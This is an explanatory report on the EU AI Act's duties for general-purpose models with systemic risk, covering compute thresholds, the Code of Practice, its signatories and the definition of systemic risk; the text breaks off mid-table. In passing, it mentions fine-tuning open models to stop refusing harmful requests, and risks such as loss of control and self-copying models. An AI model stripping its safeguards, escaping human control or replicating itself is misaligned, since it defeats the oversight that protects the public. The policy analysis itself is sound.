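# Systemic risk assessment of the largest AI models under the EU AI Act: critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and public safety

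## What does the AI Act require of the most capable AI models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until 2028. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, it bans a few practices, including social scoring. It puts strict conditions on "high-risk" uses, which include critical infrastructure, hiring and credit scoring, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

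Rules about particular uses work poorly for some AI, because the same model may draft letters for a law firm and look for flaws in a water utility's software. Chapter V of the Act instead regulates general-purpose AI models themselves. These models can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

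The strictest rules in Chapter V apply to a small group within that class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). These models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A systemic risk is a risk that is specific to these capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the products and services built on the model.

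### Models and systems, providers and downstream companies

A model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers plus the code to run it. A system is what people use, and it combines the model with an interface, instructions, filters and perhaps access to tools or data. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs OpenAI's GPT models.

This difference matters for critical infrastructure. If a software firm uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that helps keep a power grid within safe limits, the tool is an AI system, probably a high-risk one, and the firm has to show that it works reliably. The underlying model falls under Chapter V, which covers what the model lets anyone do, including someone with no connection to the grid who wants to break into it.

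The provider is responsible for the model. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether the model is sold or free. Providers based outside the Union are covered too, and must appoint a representative inside it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that hires another to build a model and then markets it is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's host. Placing on the market includes offering a model through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a phone app. It also includes purely internal use if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union.

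A downstream company builds someone else's model into its own system. It must meet any requirements the Act places on that system, while the model's provider is responsible for those on the model. A company that puts its own model into its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must meet both sets of requirements.

The European Commission describes two ways a downstream company can become the provider of a model. The first is to bring the model into the EU as part of its own system after the original developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. The second is to modify the model heavily. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats the modifier as the new provider if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute, and a systemic-risk model modified that much is still a systemic-risk model. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably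 foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. In July 2025 it thought few modifications would reach that threshold, so a bank or hospital that does ordinary fine-tuning does not become the model's provider.

### The four duties of Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give downstream companies the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation, unless it is a systemic-risk model.

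Article 55(1) then adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models, open-source or not. In plain words, and following the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must:

1. Evaluate the model, using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider has to document the results.
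2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether these lie in the model's development, its release or its use.
3. Track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
4. Protect the cybersecurity of the model and of the physical infrastructure it runs on.

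The second duty is the broadest, and the other three largely support it. Evaluations provide evidence of what a model can do, and incident reports of what it has done. Cybersecurity is included because anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can use the model without the filters or usage limits that the provider runs on its own servers.

The phrase "at Union level" limits Article 55 to large-scale risks. These include the risk that a model would let many more people attack hospital networks across several countries, but not the risk that a chatbot gives one customer bad advice about a boiler.

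Article 55 states these duties in general terms. It does not list required tests, set a pass mark or define how much risk is acceptable. A provider must notify the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, but it can decide to release the model without the Commission's approval, subject to later checks. Two companies could therefore do very different amounts of work under the same four duties. Most of the practical detail is in two other documents, neither of which has the force of the Act.

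### Who wrote the rules, and whom they bind

The European Parliament and the Council, which together pass EU legislation, adopted the Act. It binds every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively.

The Commission wrote the guidelines itself and published them on 18 July 2025, after a month of public consultation and with advice from experts convened by its Joint Research Centre. They explain which models the rules cover, who counts as the provider, and which obligations open-source developers may skip. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines do not bind providers, but says it will base its enforcement on the interpretation they set out. A company is free to read the Act differently, but it should expect to defend its reading to the Commission,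 and possibly before the Court.

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in a process open to companies and other interested parties, and it was published on 10 July 2025. Separate groups wrote its three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to the basic obligations of all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. It turns the article's four short duties into a procedure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory commits to writing a standing framework for managing systemic risk, deciding before release whether a model's risks are acceptable, and sending the AI Office a report on each model.

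The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have both confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that signs can therefore show that it complies with Article 55 by keeping to the Code. The Commission says that it will concentrate on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that it may count a company's commitments in its favour when it sets a fine.

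Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. EU product law gives stronger legal protection to companies that follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. These companies get a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities must treat them as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The Code gives no such presumption, and the Commission regards it as a temporary tool until harmonised standards for these models exist. In principle, a signatory could carry out every measure in the Code and still be in breach of Article 55. Nothing in the Act rules out such a case, but it would be awkward to bring because the Commission itself has declared the Code adequate.

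The Act originally let the Commission approve a code of practice through an implementing act (a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers in a law). Approval would have given the Code general validity across the Union, making it more than voluntary. Lawmakers removed the power to approve codes in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They said formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes of practice have "limited legal effect". The Commission's guidelines still mention the power, so they are out of date on this point.

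A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. It must tell the AI Office what measures it takes instead and explain why they are sufficient. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code, and warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that declined to sign it, because the regulator will use it as the first point of comparison.

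### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code and one that had signed a single chapter.

| Position | Companies | How they show compliance with Article 55, where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI; also Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta | Through the Safety and Security chapter |
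| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI | Through the same chapter; for transparency and copyright, xAI has to use other means |
| Declined to sign | Meta | Through other adequate means |

Meta refused to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported the refusal on the day the Commission confirmed the Code, along with a complaint from the US administration that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign. A year later, Meta was still not on the list of signatories.

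The number of signatories is a poor guide to the Code's reach, because many are small companies and a provider may sign the safety commitments without having a systemic-risk model. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that the first wave had about 26 signatories, so the list has become slightly shorter since. For large-scale risks, the signatures that matter are those of the frontier developers. Coverage is good among American and European companies, with Meta as the obvious exception, but none of the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, has signed. The Act binds them as soon as they place a model on the EU market, but the AI Office cannot hold them to the procedures of a Code they have not signed.

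### When the duties apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to any model that enters the EU market on or after that date. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them, but it maintained that they were legally in force. It expected companies that were training systemic-risk models at the time to notify it within two weeks. If a signatory had not yet carried out every commitment in the Code, the Commission promised to treat it as acting in good faith.

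That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the enforcement powers took effect, including the power to impose fines. By the end of that month, the AI Office had sent providers its first formal requests for information, as the lawyer Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The European Commission applies that date to an older model throughout its lifecycle, so an update does not by itself bring the deadline forward. The extra time is of limited use to the leading developers, because they replace their best models every few months and each new model must comply from the first day.

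The European Union's Omnibus did not postpone the duties of Article 55 or any other obligation on providers of general-purpose models. Reports that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" refer to the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. The EU postponed these to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

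For the power-grid tool described earlier, the two timetables now differ widely. The high-risk requirements don't apply to the firm that builds the tool until December 2027. If the tool runs on a systemic-risk model released after 2 August 2025, the model's provider must already meet all four duties and can already be fined.

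## When is a model large enough to count?

The AI Act has no category for "large" models. Whether a model falls under Chapter V depends on how general it is, and whether it is a systemic-risk model depends on how capable it is compared with the most advanced models.

Generality and capability are both hard to measure, so the tests for them rely on training compute, which developers can calculate. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train a model. The threshold for generality is 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold for capability is 10²⁵, a hundred times higher. The Act itself sets the higher threshold, while the lower one comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

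### The test for generality

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose AI model to display "significant generality", a phrase that the Act does not define. The article excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

The European Commission uses a rule of thumb because it decided that it could not list every task a general-purpose model would have to perform. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The threshold is based on a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act), which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and a large amount of training data are general. Training a model of that size on a lot of data takes roughly 10²³ FLOP. The Commission chose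 language because a model that generates it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is above the compute threshold, but it is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, sharpen images or write songs. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of things.

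Because code counts as text, a model built only to find and exploit software flaws could meet both parts of the rule of thumb. Its developer could still argue that the model is exempt because it performs a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines do not discuss this case. It may remain hypothetical, since most models that have been good at hacking so far have also been good at many other things.

### The test for high-impact capabilities

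A general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model under Article 51 if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

The required level is based on the most advanced models of the day, so the European Commission expects it to rise over time. A model could therefore qualify when it is released but not two years later. This fits awkwardly with the purpose of the rules, because a model that can help someone break into a hospital's network keeps that ability when a better model comes out, although the hospital's defences may have improved by then.

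On a literal reading of Article 51, a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP that matches the best models is a systemic-risk model even without a decision by the Commission. In practice, it could easily go unnoticed. The Commission is supposed to specify how to evaluate capabilities through delegated acts, which amend or supplement technical parts of a law. The Commission considers that only compute triggers the duty to notify until it has done so.

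### How to estimate training compute

An annex to the guidelines describes two methods, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. For the hardware method, the provider multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed they achieve. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

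The architecture method counts the operations in one full training pass and multiplies by the number of passes. For most standard language models there is a good shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust that parameter.

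Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold, and it agrees with the estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models. Training a model with one billion parameters on the same data would take about 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold for a general-purpose model. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, it would need roughly 1,700 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as Llama's developers used.

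| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Model A" in the guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Below both lines |
| Hypothetical small model | 1 billion | 15.6 trillion | 9.4 × 10²² | Below both lines |
| "Model C" in the guidelines | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Above 10²³ only |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above both lines |

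Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters, but its developer trained it on about eleven times as much data. As a result, it used more training compute than Model A and is above the first threshold.

The shortcut applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so using the total number would give too high a figure. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, note that complex architectures are hard to measure and call for standard methods.

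The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%, and expects the provider to document its assumptions. With that margin, a provider could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that used slightly more than 10²⁵. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so training with less precise arithmetic does not reduce the count.

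### What goes into the count

The 10²⁵ threshold applies to cumulative training compute. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, a page on the Commission's information site for the Act, includes any activity meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission generalises this, saying that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For models not classed as systemic-risk, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts.

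Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a provider keeps it private, the compute spent generating it counts, even for discarded samples. A provider that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, the compute for practice answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning should probably count, although the guidelines do not name them. If a provider merges several models, it must add up the compute used for all of them.

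Some compute is left out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing the model, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments
- training a "parent" model whose outputs are then used to teach another model
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning

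The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. It treats everything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model can therefore start below 10²⁵ floating-point operations and pass that threshold through later training, so the provider has to keep counting the compute it uses.

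This also means the provider must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

### From notification to reassessment

The procedure in Article 52 usually begins before there is a model to test. Training on this scale requires companies to reserve computing capacity in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If it is below, the provider must track the compute it actually uses and notify the Commission if it becomes clear that the model will exceed the threshold. The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider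 estimated it.

The provider can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones despite its compute. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. It will look at whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question and consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The case should therefore be easier to make for a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations than for one trained with 10²⁶.

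In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good filters is still a systemic-risk model, so safeguards do not help the provider at this stage. They belong in its work under Article 55. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. After a rejection, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

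If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the company. It can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria for this, set out in Annex XIII of the Act, include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use.

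These criteria cover factors that training compute doesn't measure. A model that can use a browser and a command line for hours without supervision is more useful to an attacker than one that only answers questions, even if both took the same compute to train. The AI Act Service Desk accepts in preliminary guidance on AI agents that autonomy and tool use can decide whether a model is designated.

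The provider can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation once six months have passed. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The Commission has been able to make classification decisions since 2 August 2025.

This depends heavily on providers reporting honestly, because training runs are hard to see from outside. Erben and colleagues look at ways to verify declared runs and detect undeclared ones, including comparing different measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

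### Modified models and open weights

For companies that modify someone else's model, the European Commission set the limit at a third of the original training compute rather than a fixed amount, because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or another 5.2 trillion tokens of training.

Developers often keep their compute figures secret. If the modifying company does not know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. This can be far stricter than the normal rule, because the largest models were trained with many times the threshold. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, but its documentation only has to cover its own changes.

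The rule can miss dangerous changes that take little compute. Training an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, for example, takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's broader test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. The Commission could therefore, in principle, treat a small but dangerous modification as a new model. But the figure gives companies little reason to expect this, and most of the responsibility for foreseeing such changes stays with the original developer.

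Article 55 also applies to open models with systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, the open-source exemptions also free non-EU companies from appointing a representative, but the Commission interprets these exemptions narrowly. The weights, architecture and usage information must be public, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires large companies to get separate permission, but it may include proportionate safety restrictions.

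### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

The main argument for using compute is that a provider can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test yet. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called it the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve oversight, because it correlates with both capabilities and risks.

Decent evidence links compute to capabilities. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of language models from their benchmark scores alone, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is quite close for a quantity that varies by many orders of magnitude, but it is less reassuring when deciding whether a model is above a fixed threshold.

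The oldest objection to a fixed compute threshold is that training methods improve, so developers can get the same abilities with less compute. Epoch AI's data includes two Chinese examples. DeepSeek-V2 took about 10²⁴ FLOP but scored like a model trained with more than four times as much. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, above it. Some of this difference is probably noise, since the same method of estimating compute from scores gave too low a figure for Llama's 405-billion-parameter model. But training methods are clearly improving, and as they do, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

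Distillation makes training compute an even less reliable measure of a model's ability. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one picks up much of the large model's ability, but the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small one's total. If a company distils its own model, the Commission's broad idea of a lifecycle might sometimes bring that compute into the total, because later development belongs to the same model, but the guidelines do not settle the point. If another company does the distilling, the compute is clearly left out.

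Developers can also improve results by letting a model work longer on each answer. "Reasoning" models do this, and the compute they use while answering does not count as training compute. For this reason, Epoch AI could not use its benchmark method on OpenAI's o1 and o3. It thought the smaller versions, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The legal publisher LexisNexis has reported growing doubts about whether pre-training compute is still the best guide to what a model can do.

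More compute would not necessarily bring specialised models under the rules. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine one such model, which designs proteins, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. The smallest version is free to download. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing and weaponising an agent. They acknowledge that their judgement is subjective and that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

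Their legal argument is stronger. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, so lawmakers evidently had biological models in mind. But the Commission can only designate a model that is already general-purpose, and the guidelines' criterion for that is human language, which ESM3 does not produce. The guidelines also list models of "physical systems" as an example of what is out of scope. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

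The paper gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP as the training compute of the smallest version, which looks wrong. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the Commission's formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹. The higher figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If it belongs to that version, the downloadable version misses the test for generality on compute as well as on language. This strengthens the paper's conclusion about the gap, but it also means that changing the language criterion would not be enough to cover the version of most concern in the paper.

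More fundamentally, the think tank CERRE (2025) argues that thresholds based on compute alone break with the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the Act, which starts from what a system is for.

The Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but maintains that a compute-based criterion is the most suitable approach for now. It says it will keep looking for alternatives, possibly including benchmarks. It can also correct individual errors, since providers can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold that do.

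*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, defends compute thresholds as a filter that should trigger further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler, who also defend them, warn against using them alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. The Act mostly follows that advice. A provider that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must assess it, and the safeguards then depend on what the provider finds. The filter is less reliable for models below the threshold, because the Commission has to notice them first.

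### How many models are above the threshold?

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and could not rule out another 22. The 33 include models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, as well as Mistral's Large 2, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. The list is also not a count of regulated models, because some of the 33 may never have been on the EU market, and most were released early enough that their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

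The number of very large models is likely to grow quickly. The first model known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. France asked for an urgent update before the duties took effect, according to a document obtained by the news service MLex, and some in industry proposed a threshold of 10²⁶. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission planned to brief EU countries that September on an update. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six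 external studies on how to classify models. One, by Erben and colleagues, proposes that regulators and experts review the threshold regularly.

Progress since then has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. In late November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular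 meeting* described the panel's work without mentioning any change.

Raising the compute threshold would solve only part of the problem. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10²⁶. A threshold at that level would have exempted many older models that no longer match the best, but it would also miss more of the efficient and distilled models, some of which the current threshold already misses. To catch those, the Commission would need to test capability as well as measure compute, and it chose to postpone work on those tests.

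## Which risks to infrastructure, cybersecurity and public safety count as systemic?

A provider that knows it has a systemic-risk model must decide which risks to assess. Article 55 refers only to "systemic risks", and the Act defines the term in one long clause that lawyers read in several ways. For companies that signed the Code, a short list in an appendix to the Code matters more than the definition. The list includes large-scale cyber-attacks, so signatories must always assess them, including attacks on power grids and hospitals. Signatories must also consider accidental failures of grids and hospitals, which are not listed, but they may conclude that these are not systemic and leave them out of the assessment.

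### The definition and its ambiguous "or"

The Act defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Point 65 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* then sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". This can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health or safety, to public security, to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.
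- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on the model.

Nothing needs to have gone wrong yet, because reasonably foreseeable effects are enough.

The "or" in the condition about the market is ambiguous. On the most natural reading, every systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, whether through wide use or through serious harm. A reader could also treat the second half as a separate test, under which a foreseeable threat to public safety would be enough without any effect on the market. That reading fits the grammar less well, because the second "due to" would introduce a cause with no stated effect. The Code also treats market impact as essential in every case.

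Which risks count as systemic may depend partly on what "Union market" means. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a narrow reading that covers only economic interests, but prefer a broad one that treats the market as a legal order that includes the protection of fundamental rights. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, suspects that the wording makes little difference. The EU adopted the Act under its power over the internal market, and large societal harms affect that market at least indirectly. The debate is mainly about harms such as discrimination, because a blackout or a wave of hospital shutdowns would hurt the economy and so affect the market under either reading.

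The "or" clearly means that a model can pose a systemic risk without having many users. If a model had only a few hundred customers but one of them could use it to shut down several ports, the harm alone would produce the market impact.

### What "specific" means

The specificity condition limits the definition most. In a statement on the EU AI Act website, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code call it the core of the definition. They wrote the Safety and Security chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it.

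Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read the word "specific". If "risk" means a broad category, such as help with cyber-attacks, hardly any risk is specific to the best models, because older models can help with cyber-attacks too. If "capabilities" include ordinary ones like writing text, which weaker models share, almost any risk qualifies. Under the third reading, which falls between these extremes, a risk is specific if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones.

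Hacker and colleagues prefer a more open definition but conclude that the comparison of levels fits the law best. This comparison matches the Act's definition of risk and a recital that describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities. The Commission also assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities go beyond what every generative model can do.

On this reading, a risk can be high without being systemic. Suppose a model used in hospital software makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 patient summaries, and weaker models do the same. The mistakes may kill people, but they are not specific to high-impact capabilities. By contrast, if a new model raises an amateur's chance of breaking into a water utility from almost nothing to one in ten, that risk is specific to those capabilities.

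The Act doesn't say what a model should be compared with. A provider could choose its own previous model, the best model that anyone can download, or what a determined person can find online. The choice matters because downloadable models catch up with frontier models. Once a downloadable model gives attackers the same help, a frontier model adds little to the danger, and its provider can argue that the risk is no longer specific, even though the utility is no safer. Hacker and colleagues describe the same "moving target problem" in the classification of models.

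They also argue that a model that poses no systemic risk, perhaps because it has near-perfect guardrails, should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. The Commission, by contrast, ignores safeguards when it classifies models.

Hacker and colleagues read the condition about spreading as referring to vertical spread, from the model down into the services built on it. A faulty model behind hundreds of products fits this reading better than a cyber-attack does, because the harm from an attack travels from the attacker to the victims over computer networks and may never pass through a product built on the model. The recitals nevertheless list offensive cyber capabilities among the risks, which in practice settles whether cyber-attacks count.

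### Accidents, attacks and whole cities

Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page contains the relevant recital, which has two lists of risks, neither presented as complete.

One is a list of harms: major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

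The other list covers concerns that "international approaches" had identified by the time lawmakers wrote the Act:

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intent
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the use of tools, including the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure
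- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, disinformation and loss of privacy
- chain reactions from a single event, which could harm "up to an entire city" or a whole community or field of activity

The recital lists accidents and attacks without ranking them. It also covers failures without an attacker, because it names reliability and autonomy among the factors that influence systemic risk.

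The recital's phrase "up to an entire city" is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level". The best solution is probably to apply "Union level" to the risk rather than to each event. A model available across the Union can create a Union-level risk even if each event would affect only one city, because an event could happen in any city. The recital doesn't set a minimum size for an event.

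### How the Code sorts the risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the definition into a procedure. A signatory first lists risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It works from five types of risk, which can overlap, one for each interest that Article 3(65) names, from public health to society as a whole. The Code gives examples that the signatory "will draw upon", including major accidents and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure. The signatory must also take into account incidents, near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

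The signatory then examines the nature of each risk. Three essential characteristics repeat the conditions of Article 3(65). The Code adds six contributing ones:

- **Capability-dependent:** the risk grows as models become more capable.
- **Reach-dependent:** it grows as more people use the model.
- **High velocity:** it can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- **Compounding or cascading:** it can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
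- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** putting things right takes extraordinary effort, money or time, if it is possible at all.
- **Asymmetric impact:** a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

An attack that shuts down a power grid could have all six contributing characteristics. The Code does not weight them or require a minimum number, so they guide the signatory's judgement but do not determine it. A risk that lacks any essential characteristic is not systemic, however many contributing characteristics it has.

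The signatory also looks at sources of risk, including what the model can do (attack computers, use tools, control physical systems), how it tends to behave (make things up, perform unreliably) and the conditions of its use, such as access to critical infrastructure. The recital's concern about models that interfere with infrastructure is therefore a possible source of risk in the Code, not a separate risk.

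Every signatory must identify and analyse four "specified systemic risks" listed in the Code for every systemic-risk model, regardless of the outcome of this process.

| Risk | Place in the Code | What a signatory has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
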